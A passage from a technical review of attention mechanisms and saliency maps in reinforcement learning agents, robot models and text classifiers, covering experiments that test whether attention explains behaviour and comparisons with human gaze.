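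The layer sizes determine how far information can travel. Within one step, a cell can draw on a square of about 36 by 36 pixels. The convolutional LSTM then passes its memory one cell further in each direction at every step. The grid is 20 cells wide, so information from one side of the screen could reach the other in about 19 steps. The agent acts on every fourth frame at 60 frames a second, so this takes a little over a second of play. In principle, the agent could attend only to the cell containing its own character and still learn that an enemy had appeared in the far corner.

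Trained agents may not do this. The weights in the convolutional LSTM would have to learn to transmit the information, and blurring in Ms. Pac-Man produced no sign that they had. The cut-off test cannot rule it out, because the transmitted information would be inside the bright cells. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not show everything behind the agent's decisions. Even so, their maps constrain the possible explanations much more than DARQN's did, since nearly all of the weight often lies on a few small cells.

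A second study, *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019), provides a different kind of evidence that the agent's answers depend on where it attends. The researchers applied the same mechanism to ImageNet photographs instead of Atari games. The controller sends four queries to one fixed image in each of up to 16 rounds, then names the object. They tested the system against adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer.

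The attention model resisted these attacks better than ResNet-152, the same type of network as its vision core. More rounds of queries made it more robust, and with 16 rounds it was more accurate against an attack of 1,000 optimisation steps than ResNet-152 was against one of 100. Successful attacks on the attention model also looked different. In one that made it label a wallet as a beaver, the changes to the image included a recognisable beaver's head. Zoran and colleagues found that such changes often drew attention away from the main object. The attack searches only for pixel changes that alter the label, so if it often redirects attention, the label must depend considerably on attention.

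### One mask without queries

Pham and Cangelosi criticise the query-driven agent's maps as hard to read. In Space Invaders, the bright spots marking the enemies are shifted to the upper left in one map and to the lower left in another. The third map follows the player's character in Space Invaders, but in Riverraid the first map does. They also list games, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, where the agent plays reasonably well but its maps seem unrelated to the screen.

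The 2025 paper that introduces the Interpretable Feature Extractor attributes the shifts to overlapping filters, as it does for DARQN's maps. The extractor therefore starts with filters that do not overlap, so each pixel belongs to exactly one cell. A small network scores each cell from its own features, and a softmax turns the scores into one mask for the whole frame. The extractor then multiplies each cell's features by its weight without summing across cells, which keeps their positions without a spatial basis. Ordinary overlapping filters process the weighted features, because they learn faster. The extractor has no queries, and in its main version no recurrence, so its attention is bottom-up.

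This design partly closes the gap described above. Before the weighting, a cell draws only on its own square of the last four frames, so it cannot contain information about an object elsewhere on the screen. But the agent's memory no longer guides its attention, and that guidance improved performance by a factor of 1.5 to 6 on five of Mott and colleagues' seven games.

After 50 million frames on each of 57 games, the agent with the extractor had a median score of 157% and a mean of 944%. The same agent with a plain network had 140% and 922%, and one with overlapping filters and attention had 146% and 955%. The mask therefore did not reduce performance. (The published table appears to have the median and mean labels reversed in these rows, since a few very high scores normally push the mean far above the median. They are swapped here.) On six games, the agent with the extractor scored slightly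 higher than the query-driven agent's published results, with a mean of 1,970% against 1,797%, but these six exclude every game on which the query-driven agent failed.

Pham and Cangelosi judged the clarity of the masks by eye and acknowledge that no standard measure of interpretability exists. A single mask also has a drawback. In Ms. Pac-Man, separate maps made it possible to connect one query with the choice of action and another with the estimated return, and a single mask would merge those maps. The changing order of the maps is not an error, because the four queries are interchangeable and a separate agent is trained for each game.

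### A robot's memory reweights its view

*AVA-VLA* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) brings memory-guided attention to robots. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, which uses a large language model to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. OpenVLA-OFT processes each moment independently, with no memory of what the robot has just done. Both models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, so no reward shapes their attention, unlike that of the Atari agents.

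Xiao and colleagues describe the task as a POMDP and add a recurrent state that serves as a rough belief state. The model plans eight movements at a time, each described by seven numbers, and the recurrent state comes from the network's internal vectors for those 56 numbers at the previous step. This state replaces the empty placeholders from which the model computes its next movements, and the model also uses it to reweight the image.

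The reweighting reverses the roles in Mott and colleagues' agent, where the memory supplied the queries and the image supplied the keys and values. Here, each image token, a vector that describes one patch of the image, supplies a query, and the recurrent state supplies the keys and values. This gives each patch a weight that estimates how much it matters now, given the robot's recent history. The language model then multiplies its attention to each patch by this weight in every layer.

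According to the supplement to *AVA-VLA*, the weights range from 0.1 to 1.9. Of two patches that would otherwise receive equal attention, one can therefore receive up to 19 times as much as the other. The model reduces its attention to dark areas on the map of weights but can still use them, because no weight is zero.

The model was tested on the simulated benchmarks LIBERO, which measures how often a robot arm completes a task, and CALVIN, which measures how many of five consecutive tasks it completes on average.

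| Version | LIBERO success rate | CALVIN tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 4.28 |
| With recurrent state in the placeholders | 97.5% | 4.63 |
| With reweighted image | 97.5% | 4.61 |
| With both (AVA-VLA) | 98.0% | 4.65 |

On LIBERO, the full AVA-VLA system succeeds on 98.0% of attempts, compared with 96.8% for the original model, OpenVLA-OFT. AVA-VLA had extra training because it starts from a trained copy of OpenVLA-OFT, but it still led by 98.3% to 96.8% when both models started from the same earlier checkpoint and trained for equally long.

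The table suggests that most of the improvement comes from giving the robot a memory of what it has just done, whether or not the model uses that memory to reweight the image. On CALVIN, the version without reweighting reaches 4.63, and reweighting adds only 0.02.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the weights identify the patches that matter, by deleting those with the lowest weights. Deleting 70% of the patches lowered the success rate on LIBERO only from 98.0% to 97.3%, and deleting 90% lowered it to 93.9%. Most of the loss at 70% was on the suite with the longest tasks, where success fell from 97.6% to 94.6%, below the original model's 95.3%. Xiao and colleagues do not report the effect of deleting patches at random, so part of this robustness may come from redundancy in the images.

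If the reweighting suppresses irrelevant parts of the image, the model should also cope better with visual changes. The results on a modified version of LIBERO are mixed. With a single policy trained on all tasks, AVA-VLA raised success from 68.7% to 74.1% in scenes with added distracting objects or a moved target, but lowered it from 91.0% to 88.9% in scenes with changed background textures. With a separate policy for each suite, it was ahead on every type of change.

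Guiding attention by memory also introduces a new kind of failure. In one example the gripper came down beside a box of chocolate pudding, and in another it failed to grip the handle of a pot firmly. The supplement attributes these failures to small errors that accumulate in the recurrent state until the model's estimate of an object's position drifts. The original model carries no memory from one image to the next, so it cannot accumulate errors in this way.

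## Testing what saliency and attention maps explain

Mott and colleagues concluded from their maps that agents scan corridors and set tripwires, but did not test this by changing the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected explanations of agents' behaviour that relied on such maps and found that almost none had been tested by experiment. They then designed experiments that changed the game to test three typical explanations.

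### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Most explanations in the survey use saliency maps, which show how strongly an agent's output responds to changes in each part of the image. Researchers can make such a map for any agent, even one without an attention mechanism. Jacobian saliency uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Perturbation saliency, which Mott and colleagues used for one of their checks, blurs parts of the image and measures how much the output changes. Object saliency finds known objects, such as enemies, paints over each one with the background colour, and records how much the estimated returns of the actions change.

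Atrey and colleagues started from 90 papers and found 46 relevant claims in 11 of them.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian saliency | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation saliency | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object saliency | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The further evidence for one of the three claims came only from watching more runs of the game, while the evidence for the other two came from changing what the agent saw. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the researchers added a pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet, which supports the claim that it had memorised the path.

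The nine claims about built-in attention, including the tripwires, come from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. Mott and colleagues injected a fish into Seaquest to test memorisation, but none of their claims in the survey concerns memorisation.

Some claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. We can observe the agent shooting at the diver, but it is unclear what observation could show that it had not made this mistake.

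### Changing the game instead of the picture

Every saliency method is a small experiment on pixels. Some methods blur part of the image, but a blurred ball never appears in the game, and a network's response to images unlike any in its training may be a poor guide to how it plays. A change in pixels may also change nothing that matters in the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore sort changes by what they alter. Faint noise alters only pixels. Mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout alters the state of the game but not the meaning of the scene, since a tunnel through the wall is still a tunnel. Moving the player may alter both the state and the meaning, so any effect could have several causes.

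They recommend stating each explanation in a fixed form that links an object that is bright on the saliency map to something the agent has learned, and then to a behaviour. In this form, the best-known claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and so it steers the ball there. If the claim is true, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

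Atrey and colleagues made these changes in ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. They used A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of the return together, to train convolutional agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each altered state, they measured the average saliency in a box around the object being studied.

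### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

In Breakout, a player who opens a tunnel through the wall can send the ball behind it, where it destroys many bricks in a row. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways without changing the shape of the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. In case this was because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. The tunnel's saliency evidently depended on its place on the screen, which undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still aim at them, since the experiment did not measure where it sent the ball.

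In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score to find its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, both relative to the unaltered game.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
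|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one value | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The alterations lowered the reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the display stayed close to its normal course. Even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of the object-saliency correlations as statistically insignificant, but their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The evidence against the maps is therefore the small size of the correlations. These correlations may also be inflated, because Atrey and colleagues set saliency to zero after an agent died, so an early death changed both measures.

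In Amidar, the maps correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with it harmed the agent. But they did not show what the agent used the score for, and they barely changed when the agent's play collapsed.

The third experiment tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player, a pattern that researchers might take as a sign that the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved enemies closer or farther away. The table gives the range of correlations between distance and saliency across the five enemies. A negative correlation means nearer enemies were more salient.

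| Map | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object saliency | −0.275 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Perturbation saliency | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Jacobian saliency | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 |

(The published table also lists −0.298 for one enemy in ordinary play under object saliency. That does not fit its p-value of 0.35 and is probably a misprint for −0.030, so the range above uses the corrected value.)

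Atrey and colleagues conclude that an enemy's distance has no substantial relation to its saliency. This is too strong for perturbation saliency in ordinary play, where all five enemies were somewhat more salient when near. The relation mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves, which suggests that something else in the game had produced it. But this test had less data, only about 110 to 150 cases for each of four enemies judging by the p-values, so it could have missed a weak effect.

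### Whether built-in attention escapes the criticism

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their evidence covers one learning algorithm, two games and feedforward agents, which have no memory. They expect their experimental method to work less well when the game is changed repeatedly for recurrent agents, which could remember earlier changes. They surveyed claims about built-in attention but did not test any.

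A defender of attention maps could reply that the agent uses the weights in its attention bottleneck to compute its action. A saliency map, by contrast, is an outside estimate of what matters, often based on images the game cannot produce.

Attention weights show where the network read information, but an explanation also needs to show how the network used it. Suppose an attention agent playing Amidar gave half of its weight to the score. It might be using the score to keep its place in a memorised route or to estimate its return, or later layers might ignore the score. The attention map would be the same in all three cases, but we would expect the agent to behave differently in each if the score changed.

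Two studies of robot models show the limits of attention maps. *STAR* (2026) changes the internal state of a vision-language-action model while it runs, and compares attention maps with and without the change for the same input. The share of attention on the object the robot was handling stayed nearly the same, so the maps did not reveal the intervention. *EWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that internally predicts future scenes. Attention could show only where information went, so the researchers replaced these predictions with ones from another run of the same task. In two cases, the robot's first grasp went where the substituted prediction indicated and missed the bottle. Once the replacement stopped, the robot found the bottle and grasped it. This showed that the robot used the predictions to decide where to reach.

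### The dispute over attention in language processing

Researchers in language processing had the same debate in 2019, with more experiments. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In most of its tests, an LSTM processes the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word, and soft attention averages the vectors.

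Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a network's output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings, and the correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. When the network processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens the agreement, because each word's vector may contain information from every other word. The vision core in Mott and colleagues' Atari agent can mix information between screen cells in the same way.

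Jain and Wallace also changed the weights of trained networks while keeping everything else fixed. For one negative review, the network had put much of its attention on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the output unchanged at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights also often made little difference. But shuffling changed the output considerably in some cases, such as hospital notes that a network had classified as describing diabetes, where a few telling words mattered.

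Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network's attention weights depend on parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one valid explanation without being the only one. Many ways of weighting the words in a 179-word text can produce the same yes-or-no answer. Similarly, many ways of weighting the parts of an Atari screen can lead an agent to the same action, since it has at most 18 to choose from.

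They proposed checking first whether a network needs attention. When they made all attention weights equal, F1 scores for classification (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles. Attention maps are therefore of little interest for the news task. By the same reasoning, the tie on Enduro between fixed queries and the controller's queries gives no reason to think that changing the queries mattered in that game.

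Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original outputs while putting their attention on different words. These networks matched the original accuracy on all four datasets, so different attention can lead to the same answers. To test whether the weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that processes each word separately.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes notes (F1) | Film reviews (F1) |
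|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped most, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse here and on a third dataset, but did as well as the originals on a fourth.

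The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the network reached its output. They accept that anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention weights should be cautious. The dispute concerned recurrent text classifiers, so its results do not transfer directly to game-playing agents, but the same tests can be run on a trained attention agent by equalising, shuffling or replacing its attention weights and measuring the score.

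### Interventions on attention inside agents

Few researchers have run such tests on agents with built-in attention. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added two masks to an Atari agent, one for its choice of action and one for its estimate of the return. Each mask multiplies the features at each location by a weight between 0 and 1. After training, they inverted the action mask, so that a weight of 0.9 became 0.1.

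| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beam Rider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

Inverting the mask ruined the agent's play, which shows that the later layers do not ignore the mask. The result is weaker evidence that the bright areas explain the agent's decisions. Inversion also amplifies everything the agent had learned to suppress, giving the later layers input they had never received, and almost any drastic change to the features might have ruined the agent's play. A fairer comparison would dim the bright areas and, separately, dim other areas of the same size.

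Itaya and colleagues also came closer to the kind of test Atrey and colleagues recommend, by changing objects in Seaquest. As the submarine rose for air, they painted a full oxygen gauge over the real one. The submarine kept rising for two of the frames shown and then dived again, so the displayed gauge seems to control when the agent surfaces. The action mask stopped highlighting the gauge as soon as it appeared full. This is good evidence for the interpretation the mask suggests, but it is a single example, as is their test with an added fish.

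Evidence on a much larger scale comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without its usual search. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a unit, and each attention head has its own set of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. One head often moved information from the destination square of the player's move after next to the destination square of the next move, apparently using information about a later move to help evaluate the current one.

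Jenner and colleagues tested this by setting that single entry to zero in 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network normally solved. In more than 10% of them, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Deleting the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In this case, inspecting the weights would have revealed a connection that mattered. But the entry was the head's largest in only 29.8% of the puzzles, and establishing its role took an intervention.

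Later studies of the same network give the head a more complicated role. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the head moves different information depending on the pattern of squares in a puzzle, and that for some patterns it does not directly use the square of the move after next. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the network reaches the right move in an intermediate layer and then abandons it because learned preferences override the look-ahead. In such puzzles, the network can choose the wrong move even when its attention weights are in the right place.

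### Following saliency through training

Another line of work makes saliency maps easier to test by turning them into numbers. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) computes its metrics from saliency, and its agents have no attention mechanism despite the title. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the neurons that contributed to it, then repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. If one neuron contributes 8 to an output of 10 and another contributes 2, those are their shares, and each share is then divided in the same way. One metric averages the relevance of each object, such as a ball or paddle. The other records which combinations of objects individual neurons respond to.

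They tested the metrics on three versions of Pong. The first has one ball, the second adds a ball that earns no points, and in the third the agent gains a point for returning the added ball and loses one for missing it. They trained 50 agents on each version. They then sent both balls towards the agent at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to reach both, in 100 different arrangements. Agents tended to go for the ball with the higher relevance. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes played it, which would not have been clear from their score alone.

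Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar profile throughout training to four algorithms on four Atari games. The algorithms were DQN, its variant QR-DQN, A2C and PPO, which, like A2C, learns a policy directly. In Breakout, all four first shifted relevance from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN, but about 20% in A2C and PPO.

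Beylier and colleagues tested a prediction from the profiles by recolouring the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little relevance, affected none of the agents. They reproduced their main findings with three other saliency methods. This use of saliency is stronger than most in the 2019 survey, partly because the claim is more modest. They claim that an agent relies on the bricks, without specifying whether it recognises tunnels or aims at them.

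Their experiment with a simulated human arm is less conclusive. Agents that pressed coloured buttons in fixed places relied more on their sense of joint positions and forces than on vision, which Beylier and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting. Agents trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres gave the buttons more relevance, but they averaged only −4.5 points, against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons. A more direct test would move the buttons for agents that had learned with fixed ones. The method also requires researchers to choose the objects to measure in advance, so it can miss features such as the distance between two objects.

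None of these studies can compare a map with the true reasons for an agent's action, because nobody knows those reasons. Some researchers compare maps with human gaze, but this cannot establish what the network computed. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through. It matches the reference emulator exactly on 64 games. Because every operation in the console is known, researchers can produce a saliency map for a pixel and check it against the instructions and memory that determined the pixel's colour. They have so far demonstrated this for the path from the joystick to the screen. The system can expose explanation methods that fail on a known machine, but a method that passes could still fail on a trained network.

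## Comparing agents' attention with people's

Several groups have judged an agent's attention by comparing it with recordings of where people look while playing the same games. The comparison depends on why people look where they do. People who learn from reward also face the circular problem that Whitehead and Ballard described, because they have to know what matters in order to learn efficiently.

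### How people learn what to attend to

Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement learning in multidimensional environments relies on attention mechanisms*, used brain imaging to study people learning a task in which only one of several dimensions predicted reward. Their results suggest that a network of regions in the frontal and parietal cortex selects the relevant dimension and revises the choice through trial and error. They had to infer attention indirectly, whereas Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) measured it in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*.

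In their experiment, 25 people in a brain scanner repeatedly chose one of three stimuli, each made up of a face, a landmark and a tool. Only one of these dimensions mattered in each game. If it was tools, a stimulus with the target tool, such as a wrench, earned points 75% of the time, and the others earned points 25% of the time. A new game with a new target began every 25 trials. On average, participants learned 11.3 of 25 games, meaning they chose the target on each of the last five trials.

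An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each dimension. The scanner provided another measure, because faces, landmarks and tools evoke different patterns of brain activity. The two measures correlated only moderately (0.34), and Leong and colleagues combined them into three attention weights per trial.

They then compared four models of learning. In each, the value V of a stimulus is a weighted sum of the values v of its three features. When the reward r arrives, the model computes the prediction error δ = r − V and updates each feature of the chosen stimulus:

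v_d ← v_d + η · φ_d · δ

Here d is the dimension, η the learning rate and φ_d the weight on that dimension. Suppose all three features have a value of 0.4, the learning rate is 0.3, and the person gives 80% of their attention to the tool and 10% to each of the others. A reward of 1 produces an error of 0.6, which raises the tool's value by 0.144 and the values of the face and the landmark by 0.018 each. With equal attention, all three would rise by 0.06.

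The four models used the measured weights for choosing, for learning, for both or for neither. The model that used them for both predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 participants. Its values and prediction errors also matched activity in the brain regions usually associated with those quantities.

Feedback in turn redirected attention. The dimension that participants attended to most contained the feature with the highest learned value on 61% of trials, and on 72% of the trials where their attention was most concentrated. They switched dimensions on about a third of trials, more often after an unrewarded trial. Learned value was a better predictor of their attention than recent rewards or choices were, although its advantage over recent rewards was not significant for the brain-based measure alone.

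Attention of this kind reduces the number of values a learner needs. Three dimensions with three features each allow 27 stimuli, and a learner that stores a separate value for each must try them all. One that attends only to faces needs three values. With ten such dimensions there would be 59,049 stimuli, but still only three values to learn. This works only if the learner attends to the right dimension, so it matters that a run of unrewarded trials can shift attention to another one.

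Leong and colleagues measured attention without manipulating it, so something else, such as a participant's current guess about the rule, could drive both looking and learning. People may also have more than one reason for looking where they do. According to one theory, they attend to whatever best predicts reward, and according to another, to whatever they are most uncertain about. A proposed compromise is that they attend to what predicts reward when choosing and to what is uncertain when learning from the outcome. A model with separate weights for choosing and learning fitted slightly better, but the outcome appeared for only half a second, and the task was poorly suited to testing the theory about uncertainty.

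### Atari agents and recorded gaze

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' attention with the gaze of expert players on six Atari games. The gaze recordings came from the Atari-HEAD dataset, for which the games advanced almost frame by frame so players had time to look carefully. The players scored about 35 times as high as the human reference in earlier deep reinforcement learning studies.

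Agents often end up in situations that experts avoid, so nobody has recorded human gaze for those frames. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict where an expert would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze in held-out play sessions of the same six games. They compared these predictions with perturbation saliency maps of PPO agents, which had no attention mechanism.

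They used two measures of similarity. The correlation between the two maps treats every mismatch alike, while the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence mainly penalises the agent for neglecting places where the person looks. If the person looks only at the ball, an agent with half of its saliency on the ball and half on the score has a divergence of 0.69, and one with 1% on the ball has a divergence of 4.6. The KL divergence is useful because people can monitor something without looking at it (covert attention), so an agent that also attends to the score may still match the person.

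Averaged over the games, the correlation rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. More than half of the final correlation was therefore present before the agent had learned anything, probably because even an untrained network responds to conspicuous parts of the image. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

Guo and colleagues also measured how closely similarity followed the game score across ten points during training. As controls, they replaced the human map with either a map of motion on the screen or a map of conspicuous colours, edges and brightness. The table gives the correlation between the score and similarity to each map.

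| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Conspicuous features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.26 |

In the sixth game, Montezuma's Revenge, the agents never scored. Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because score and similarity both tend to rise during training, and two rising quantities correlate even if neither affects the other. On Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, similarity to simple motion followed the score nearly as well as similarity to people's attention did.

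Comparing learning algorithms avoids part of this problem. Among agents trained with six other methods, including DQN and A2C, those with higher scores also tended to have more human-like maps, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games.

### When agents and people look at different things

Human-like attention does not seem to guarantee good play. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps were more human-like in frames from just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary frames. In one example, the agent's map highlighted both its character and a ghost, as the predicted human gaze did, and the agent ran into the ghost. Guo and colleagues interpret such cases as good perception combined with a bad policy. The similarity may also be higher because these frames usually contain a nearby enemy, which would draw the attention of both people and agents.

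In Montezuma's Revenge, the difference between agents' and people's attention seems to reveal a fault in the agents. Their attention maps were less human-like before the agents lost a life, and in one frame the agent's map missed an enemy that the human map marked. The agents also responded poorly to late stages of the game that only the human experts had reached. There, their maps highlighted a familiar ladder and missed an enemy the agents had never encountered.

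Other differences are reasonable consequences of how the agent works. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at a factor of 0.99 and almost none at 0.9. Attention was most human-like at 0.9. At higher factors, the Seaquest agent attended more to the oxygen gauge, and at 0.9999 the Breakout agent's attention map centred on the number of lives left.

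People rarely look at such things because they can remember them between checks. An agent that acts on only the last few frames has no such memory, so it has to read the gauge again each time. More human-like attention also did not consistently come with higher scores. A factor of 0.9 raised the score by 15% on Seaquest and 18% on Ms. Pac-Man, but on most of the games the agents scored best with the default of 0.99, which made their attention less human-like.

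Gaze and saliency also measure different things. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze and must move their eyes to gather detail, whereas the agent receives the whole frame in equal detail. Butko and Movellan's searcher, for example, often looked beside a likely target. A saliency map centred on the target would count as a mismatch with that gaze, even if the agent and the searcher used the same information.

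### Gaze scores for built-in attention

Nikulin and colleagues tested whether attention built into an agent resembles human gaze, and whether adding it lowers the agent's score. Their module, Free-Lunch Saliency, sits between the convolutional layers of the standard Atari network and the layer that combines their output. It computes a positive weight for each location and multiplies the features there by that weight. The weights do not have to sum to one. The network keeps track of positions because it does not sum the features across locations. The module adds about 9% to the network's parameters.

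They compared the resulting maps with Atari-HEAD gaze recordings using several measures. One of them, the shuffled AUC, is the probability that the map is brighter at a place where a person looked in the current frame than at a place where people looked in some other frame. A map at chance scores 0.5. The comparison uses gaze from other frames because people tend to look near the centre, which would otherwise raise the score of any map with a bright centre.

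The table compares the plain network, the network with the module, and the paper's version of DARQN without recurrence. Scores are averages over five trained agents.

| Game | Plain network, score | Module, score | DARQN version, score | Module, gaze match | DARQN version, gaze match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 601 | 0.530 | 0.758 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,182 | 0.530 | 0.527 |
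| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 3,111 | 0.520 | 0.604 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,453 | 0.453 | 0.502 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 2,096 | 0.656 | 0.679 |

On Beam Rider, which has no gaze recordings, the module scored 6,634 and the plain network 6,949. The module therefore reduced performance little, if at all. Its large gain on Space Invaders is uncertain, because the standard deviation of that score was 13,230.

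The agent with the module outscored the DARQN version on all five games in the table, even though its attention matched human gaze less well on four of them. Other measures give different rankings of the maps. The module had by far the best match on Enduro under a measure that does not correct for the tendency to look near the centre. Nikulin and colleagues found that none of the designs they compared was clearly best.

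They also report that all their models beat chance, but some of their published figures are below chance, including the module's 0.453 on Seaquest. A second version of the module, designed to produce sharper maps, scored 0.693 on Seaquest but only 0.419 on Space Invaders.

### Accuracy and human-like paths

For models that choose glimpses, researchers can compare the sequence of looks, or scanpath, with a person's. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) did this in *EVA* for hard-attention image classifiers, using small photographs with recorded human gaze. They describe an "alignment tax", in which changes that make such a model more accurate often make its scanpaths less human-like.

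Their own model, EVA, learns from category labels and a reward for correct answers, with no gaze data. It adds three components to a recurrent attention model with two layers of memory. The first, a convolutional network, processes the sharp patch. The second controls how randomly the model chooses where to look. The 2014 model drew locations with a fixed spread, but EVA widens the spread when its recent errors differ from their longer-term average. The third, a gate, limits how much each glimpse changes the memory used for the answer.

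In the table, human-likeness combines several measures of similarity between scanpaths. A model that always looked at the centre would score roughly 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 model, one patch per glimpse | 62.3% | −0.041 |
| 2014 model, with a coarser second patch | 61.6% | −0.016 |
| DRAM, one patch | 64.8% | −0.021 |
| DRAM, with a coarser second patch | 62.2% | 0.044 |
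| Two-layer model, one patch | 64.2% | 0.026 |
| Two-layer model, with a coarser second patch | 58.2% | 0.057 |
| EVA, convolutional network only | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| EVA, without control of the spread | 75.1% | 0.032 |
| EVA, without the gate | 79.0% | 0.026 |
| EVA, complete | 79.8% | 0.064 |

The trade-off is clearest in the three older designs. In each, the coarser second patch lowered accuracy and made the scanpaths more human-like. But the complete EVA is both the most accurate and the most human-like model in the table, so the trade-off is not strict. The human-likeness values are small. Even Gazeformer, which was trained directly on human gaze, reached only 0.068, so it may be hard to tell a good imitation from a mediocre one on this scale.

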